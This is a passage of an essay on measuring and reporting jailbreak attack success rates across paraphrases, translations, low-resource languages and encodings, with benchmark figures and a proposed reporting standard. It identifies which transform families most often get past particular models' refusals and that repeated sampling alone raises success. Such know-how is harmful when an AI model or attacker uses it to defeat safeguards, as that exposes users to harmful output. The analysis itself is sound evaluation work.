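The students' freedom to choose is another problem, because they may have used different techniques on tasks of different difficulty. They had nine tasks, from eliciting biased statements to extracting a secret word, and almost half of the attempts at one task succeeded. Suppose every technique succeeds 40% of the time on easy tasks and 5% of the time on hard ones. If one in eight encoding conversations involves an easy task, encoding will succeed 9.4% of the time overall. If 35% of the conversations using another technique involve easy tasks, that technique will succeed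 about 17% of the time. This would reproduce the reported gap even though the two techniques are equally effective.

Skill and timing could have similar effects. Stronger students may prefer certain techniques, and some students may try an encoding only after everything else has failed. Assigning techniques to students and tasks at random would remove most of these differences, but would show less about what attackers do when they choose their own techniques.

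## How to combine the scores under each answer

GPT-4o and Gemma 7B have almost the same average attack success rate in SORRY-Bench but very different weak points. These are their rates, in percent, for each group of transforms, averaged from the published table as before.

| | GPT-4o | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 40.4 | 22.0 |
| Chinese and French | 32.0 | 28.5 |
| Low-resource languages | 29.0 | 75.0 |
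| Encodings | 24.5 | 0.0 |
| Average of the four | 31.5 | 31.4 |
| Highest of the four | 40.4 | 75.0 |

Each group has at least 880 prompts, so chance accounts for only a few percentage points of these differences. Whether 31% is a fair summary of both models depends on what the four scores measure.

### If there is one weakness

Under the one-factor hypothesis, averaging cancels some of the error in the individual scores. If *k* standardised scores all correlate at *r* with one another, the share of variation in their average that comes from the shared factor is

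reliability of the average = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*).

If scores from different transforms correlate at 0.5, the score from one transform has a reliability of 0.5, the combined score from four has 0.80, and the combined score from twelve has 0.92. If they correlate at 0.9, one transform already gives a reliability of 0.9, and adding three more raises it only to 0.97.

A related formula gives the effective number of independent tests:

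*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

The effective number of tests, *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), is the number of unrelated scores whose average would vary as much as the average of *k* scores that correlate at *r*. Four tests that correlate at 0.9 count as 4 / 3.7, or about 1.1. Twelve such tests also count as about 1.1, because the result can never exceed 1 / *r*. A tester who believes the tests all measure the same weakness can therefore drop most of them and spend the money on more base requests.

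Noise lowers the measured correlation, so this formula can make repeated versions of one test look like separate tests. In the earlier example, where noise reduced a true correlation of 0.9 to 0.57, the formula gives 1.05 tests for the true correlation and 1.27 for the measured one.

Small samples of models also make the correlations uncertain. In SORRY-Bench, scores on the paraphrases and on the Chinese and French translations had a correlation of 0.88, but with eight models the true value could plausibly be from about 0.46 to 0.98, so the two groups count as between 1.0 and 1.4 tests. For all four groups, the average correlation is about −0.09 and the formula returns 5.5 tests out of four, which isn't a meaningful count but is a sign that these scores don't behave like repeated measurements of one thing.

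If a single factor does explain the scores, a short test can be enough. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried adaptive testing, which picks each new request according to how the model handled the previous ones. The most informative request is one the model has an even chance of refusing. A request with a 95% chance of refusal provides only about a fifth as much information, if it separates strong models from weak ones equally well.

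On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and a test of over-refusal, using about ten adaptively chosen requests to estimate the full scores gave 18–34% less error than using ten random ones. The resulting rankings correlated with the full rankings at 0.92 to 0.94. But with 50 requests, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks, so adaptive selection is mainly useful for very short tests. The requests were in their original form, and nobody has shown that ten are enough for a suite of transforms.

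Even if one factor underlies all the scores, averages are only comparable within one test suite. A 20% success rate on easy transforms indicates a different level of weakness than a 20% rate on hard ones. Item response theory can put scores from different suites on a common scale, provided that some models were tested on both.

### If there are several weaknesses

If the prompts measure several weaknesses, the average depends on how much weight each weakness gets. The four-way average above weights the four groups equally. A plain average over all 14 transforms would give the five paraphrases 36% of the weight and the two easy translations 14%. GPT-4o's average would then be 32.2% and Gemma's 28.0%, so changing the weights alone would turn the tie into a four-point lead for Gemma.

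More lopsided suites have larger effects. The next table assumes that every added transform scores the same as the average for its group.

| Suite | GPT-4o | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ten paraphrases and one encoding | 39.0% | 20.0% |
| One paraphrase and ten encodings | 25.9% | 2.0% |
| One paraphrase and ten low-resource languages | 30.0% | 70.2% |

A tester who writes ten paraphrases because they are easy to write, adds one cipher for variety, and averages all eleven scores has in effect given paraphrases ten times the weight of the cipher. This weighting is easy to miss because the result is labeled an average.

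The cipher may affect the ranking of models even less than its weight suggests. Suppose that the ten paraphrases correlate at 0.9 with each other, the cipher correlates with none of them, and all eleven scores vary equally between models. The cipher has 9% of the weight, but the overall average correlates at 0.99 with the paraphrase average and at only 0.10 with the cipher score, so a reader learns almost nothing about the cipher from the overall average.

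Scores that barely vary between models also have little influence on how a combined score ranks them. HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, combines HarmBench and four other datasets into one normalised mean. Stewart and colleagues found that almost every model passed three of the other four, so those three do little to separate the models, whatever their official weight, while HarmBench does much more.

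Averaging within each family first keeps ten paraphrases from counting ten times as much as one cipher. But even if every family gets equal weight, the result depends on how we choose to group the prompts into families. If all five translations form one family, GPT-4o averages 31.7% and Gemma 26.1%. If the translations are split by how much training text each language has, the two models tie again.

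Finding the weights at which the ranking changes is more useful. If people use only English paraphrases and low-resource languages, Gemma has the lower overall rate as long as fewer than about 29% of requests are in low-resource languages. A buyer may not know the exact share but can often tell whether it is above or below 29%. Some pairs of models rank the same way under any weights. Llama 3 8B, for example, always ranks as safer than Llama 3 70B because it scored lower in all four groups, though only barely on encodings.

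A profile, which lists the score for each family, avoids the need to choose weights. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting abilities separately where benchmarks measure different things, and justifying the weights in any total. They also found that pooling made a short test rank models less accurately. The ranking from a 25-item truthfulness test had a correlation of 0.73 with the full ranking on one truthfulness benchmark, but this fell to 0.60 when they spread the 25 items over all eight benchmarks. If there are three separate weaknesses, a short test for each is better than one general test.

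Profiles are noisier than averages, however. With 600 prompts and a true success rate of 30%, the overall rate has a margin of error of about 4 points if the prompts behave independently. Dividing the prompts evenly among twelve transforms leaves 50 for each, and each transform's rate has a margin of about 13 points. Many of the peaks and dips in such a profile would be due to chance, so with a small test there is good reason to report families rather than individual transforms.

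### If comprehension explains some of the scores

Gemma's score of 0% on encodings lowers its average by ten points. If Gemma could not read the encoded requests, that drop has nothing to do with refusal. Without encodings, the averages are 33.8% for GPT-4o and 41.8% for Gemma, so the models no longer tie and GPT-4o does better by eight points.

The more likely explanation is that Gemma could not read the encoded requests, since Xie and colleagues report that most of the models they tested failed to understand them. But they did not test Gemma on harmless questions in the same encodings, so we don't know whether it could read them.

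To correct for this, the tester should replace each attack success rate with the conditional success rate. If GPT-4o could read 60% of the encoded requests (an invented figure), its conditional rate on encodings would be about 41%, almost the same as its rate on paraphrases, so it would no longer look safer under encodings. Where a model can read almost none of the requests, the tester should leave the cell blank and say so, because a zero would count the failure to read as safety.

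Success rates have to be corrected for comprehension before they are averaged. Suppose a model reads every request in one cipher and answers 10% of them, but reads only 10% of the requests in a second cipher and answers 5% of the total. Of the requests it can read, it answers 10% in the first cipher and 50% in the second. Dividing the average success rate (7.5%) by the average comprehension rate (55%) gives about 14%, which obscures the high rate on the second cipher.

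With 100 prompts, that 50% would be based on only about ten understood requests. Weighting it equally with the well-measured 10% would make the average unreliable, so it may be better to report the two ciphers separately.

Uncorrected scores are still useful to a company that plans to run this exact version of Gemma. It can reasonably take some comfort in the 0%, because an attacker who tries these four encodings will get nothing from the model. The score offers no such comfort to a developer training a more capable successor, which may learn to read the encodings.

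### Five ways to report the same results

Five methods of reporting are common or easy to compute, and they suit different readers.

| Method | Question it answers | Who needs it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | How often do the prompts in this suite succeed? | A developer comparing versions of one model on a fixed suite | Changes when the suite changes |
| Weighted mean | How often would requests succeed in a given mix of uses? | A company with many ordinary users | The weights may be guesses |
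| Worst family | How high is the rate where the model is weakest? | Anyone facing an attacker who knows which transform works | Noise inflates it, and it ignores the other families |
| Union coverage | How many requests can someone get answered by trying everything? | Anyone facing an attacker who can retry | Grows with the number of transforms and with judging errors |
| Profile | Where is the model weak? | A developer deciding what to fix | Noisy, and gives no overall ranking |

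Ordinary users who get past a model's safeguards mostly do so by accident. A teenager might ask about something dangerous in slang, or a parent might ask in Tamil, because that is how they normally write. For these users, the relevant figure is the mean score across forms, weighted by how often people write in each one.

For an English-language service with 90% paraphrases, 8% Chinese and French and 2% low-resource languages, the weighted means are 39.5% for GPT-4o and 23.6% for Gemma. For a service in southern India with 70% of requests in low-resource languages and the rest in English, the means are 32.4% for GPT-4o and 59.1% for Gemma. The weights are invented, but they show that the better model can depend on the customer.

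Real usage data are hard to find. In the red-teaming challenge that Giarrusso and colleagues organised, 696 of the 1,364 conversations (51%) used impersonation or a fictional scenario, and 139 (10%) used encoding and obfuscation. Those shares could serve as rough weights for inexperienced attackers, but they would be poor weights for ordinary users because the students who took part were trying to break the model. A company's own logs would be a better source.

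A deliberate attacker can ignore the transforms that fail. If the attacker already knows the model's weak point, the worst family's rate matters most, and Gemma's 75% is far more alarming than GPT-4o's 40%. But the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. If four families all have a true rate of 30% and the tester uses 50 requests for each, the highest measured rate will be about 37% on average. The tester can avoid this bias by using half the requests to identify the worst family and the other half to measure its rate.

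An attacker who doesn't know the weak point can try one transform after another, so the right measure is union coverage, the share of requests the model answers under at least one transform. SORRY-Bench's published rates give only a range for it. GPT-4o answered 49% of requests reworded with technical terms, and Gemma answered 78% of requests translated into Marathi. Union coverage over the 14 transforms is therefore at least 49% for GPT-4o and 78% for Gemma, and it could be 100% for both.

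The choice of measure can change the headline enormously. In their test of a made-up letter code on Llama 3.1 8B, Maple and colleagues found that the average variant succeeded on 2.7% of requests and the best on 17%, while at least one of the 36 variants succeeded on 43%. They propose publishing the relative gap between the best and the mean:

(best − mean) / best

This measure is 0 if all variants do equally well and approaches 1 if one variant is far ahead of the rest. For the letter code on Llama it is 0.84, so the best result is a poor guide to a typical one. Maple and colleagues recommend union coverage to defenders who are deciding what to fix, which is sensible if somebody checks the successes by hand.

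### Success rates need a threat model

Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft argue that comparing two attack success rates is meaningful only if the quantities the tester is trying to estimate are comparable (conceptual coherence) and the test measures those quantities (measurement validity). Their argument applies to all five methods.

Their analogy is a medical trial that compares the share of patients who survive two years on a new drug with the share who survive three years on the old one. Adding more patients would not make that comparison fair. Published comparisons of attacks have a similar flaw. In one study, an attack that varied the model's settings had a success rate of 89%, against 31% for an attack that adds a string found by automated search. However, the researchers selected the best of 392 replies per request for the first attack and generated only one reply per request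 for the second.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested the effect of repetition alone. They sent Llama 2 7B the 160 requests from another study without any attack, sampling 50 replies to each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of the 17 attacks in the original study had reached 88% on the same model, also with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, and many of the requests were hardly harmful, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, most of the best attack's apparent success may have come from repeated attempts.

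To prevent such mismatches, they want testers to state a threat model with three parts:

- what counts as a success
- which harmful requests matter, and how often each kind occurs
- what the attacker knows and can do, including the resources available

The way a tester combines repeated attempts into one result then has to match the threat model.

For surface transforms, the third part largely determines how to combine the scores. A weighted mean suits a person who asks once in everyday language, while union coverage suits an attacker with translation software and unlimited attempts. Comparing GPT-4o's mean with Gemma's union coverage would be the same mistake as comparing two-year with three-year survival rates.

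Attempt limits can reverse a ranking. On Vicuna 7B, Nguyen and colleagues found that an attack which repeatedly rewrites the request beat a fictional-scenario attack by 32 percentage points when the rewriting attack had up to 25 attempts and the other had one. When both were limited to five replies, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole reversal.

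The distribution of requests is the hardest part to supply, because nobody knows how often people make each kind of harmful request. But every average implies some distribution, and stating a guess explicitly at least lets readers substitute their own.

### What benchmarks and system cards do now

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) give the clearest current example of a combined score in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. They tested eight open-weight models with 264 base requests and eleven attacks, and each attack supplies about one eleventh of the results. They pool the replies, calculate the share that break the rules, and divide that share by a fixed reference model's share. A model with at most half the reference rate is rated "Very Good", and one with at least three times the reference rate is rated "Poor". "Excellent" requires an absolute rate of 0.1% or less.

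Each attack has one eleventh of the weight, so a single attack can change a model's overall rate considerably. Removing an attack that always succeeds would lower an overall rate of 30% to 23%. The overall rate also depends on the mix of attacks. Role play and templates had a mean success rate of 35.7%, while encodings and several other categories had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%. The rate across all models and attacks was 18.65%. Adding five more encodings with a rate of 13% each would lower that to about 17% without making any model safer.

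Maple and colleagues acknowledge that the rates for encoded prompts may be low because the models failed to decode them. Three of the five large models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. They may have been unable to read the prompts or may have recognised the attacks, or the judge may have misread their replies. The results can't separate these explanations, but asking the models harmless questions in the same forms would help.

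The benchmark publishes rates by attack category only as averages over all the models. The team withheld detailed results for individual models because it could not yet attach proper margins of error. That decision is fair, because each type of hazard has only 24 base requests, so one reply to an unaltered request changes a model's baseline rate by about four percentage points. But a buyer who sees only a model's overall grade can't tell which categories of attack it is most vulnerable to.

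The judge adds further uncertainty. On a set of human-labelled replies, it flagged 37.9% of the acceptable ones as violations and missed 16.4% of the real violations. At those error rates, it would have reported a violation rate of at least 37.9% on the benchmark, however few of the replies were real violations. The reported rate was half that, so the judge must have had a lower false-alarm rate on the benchmark's replies. Error rates from one mix of replies evidently can't be used to correct the results for another.

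Other evaluations publish a ranking alongside more detailed results. *A Safety Report*, a 2026 evaluation of several leading models, ranks GPT-5.2 first, with an average safe rate of 91.59% on its standard benchmarks, and Gemini 3 Pro second, with 88.06%. It also reports that most models did well on tests of refusal but Qwen3-VL scored only 45.00% on a test of social bias, a weakness that an average would make hard to see.

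Developers' own system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models, tend to keep different kinds of result apart:

- Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 reports harmless replies to single harmful requests, refusals of benign requests and behaviour in longer conversations separately. It also compares results with and without the system prompt that Anthropic uses on its own website.
- OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) has separate sections for disallowed content, jailbreaks and prompt injection.
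- OpenAI's preview card for GPT-5.6 shows performance as a curve over different amounts of reasoning.

These divisions are based on the type of risk or the setting rather than the form of the request, so a single jailbreak score can still average results from prompts in slang, Tamil and base64.

Summary claims are also common. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol, citing offline tests and internal and external jailbreak testing. A model can become more robust overall while staying the same, or even getting worse, on a particular family of transforms.

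Attack scores also need to appear beside results for harmless requests. Anthropic explains that the classifiers screening requests to Claude Fable 5 have a wider "safety margin" than those for its earlier models. This gives greater assurance that harmful requests will not get through, but the classifiers also block more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The attack success rate alone would not show these false alarms.

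### The case for a single number

Most people who use safety results will never read a table of fourteen transforms. A single number is easy to remember and track over time, and it gives a procurement officer the ranking needed to choose between five chatbots. It can also be harder to manipulate, because a company that can choose among separate scores will probably advertise its best one. A total with weights fixed in advance removes that choice.

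Stewart and colleagues criticize composite scores but accept that they can rank models by overall safety, and that this is sometimes enough. They object to inferring from a higher rank that a model is safer in any particular respect. Safety decisions often depend on such inferences.

For example, a procurement officer with only the four-way average would regard GPT-4o and Gemma as equal. But if the chatbot is for Tamil speakers, the officer is choosing between rates of about 30% and 75%.

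Instead of relying on one number, a buyer could set a maximum rate for every family and then rank the passing models by a mean weighted for its own users. With a maximum of 50%, Gemma would fail because of its rate on low-resource languages, and GPT-4o would pass. This rule is almost as simple as a ranking, and good scores in other families can't offset a serious weakness in one.

Any such limit needs a margin of error, because a model that passes by two points has not clearly passed. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, calculate that 75 successes in 150 prompts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 41.7% to 58.3%. They also ran one attack on Llama 3.1 8B with small differences in set-up, such as the chat template and numerical precision. The attack's success rate varied from 71% to 85% among reasonable configurations that kept a system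 prompt.

Publishing a single combined score does little harm when every plausible set of weights gives the same ranking, as with the two Llama models. Otherwise, publishing only that score hides how the choice of weights affected the ranking.

### A short reporting standard

Much of what a reader needs is already in the tester's files, because the tester has the reply to every prompt. The main extra cost is running harmless questions through the same transforms. A report on surface transforms should state its threat model, including the number of attempts per request, and then give:

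1. **The score for each family.** List the transforms in each family, the rate on unaltered requests, the margins of error and the judge's accuracy on that family.
2. **Accuracy on harmless questions in the same form.** Include how often the model refuses them, and give conditional success rates where comprehension is high enough to estimate them.
3. **Correlations between families across models, with their uncertainty.** State how many models the figures cover and how many of those are related. A tester with only one model can't calculate these and should cite a larger study.
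4. **Overlap across requests.** Give union coverage together with the figure expected if successes were independent, and the overlap between two versions of the same transform as a baseline.
5. **The weights behind any total.** Explain where they come from, and say which other plausible weights would change the ranking.
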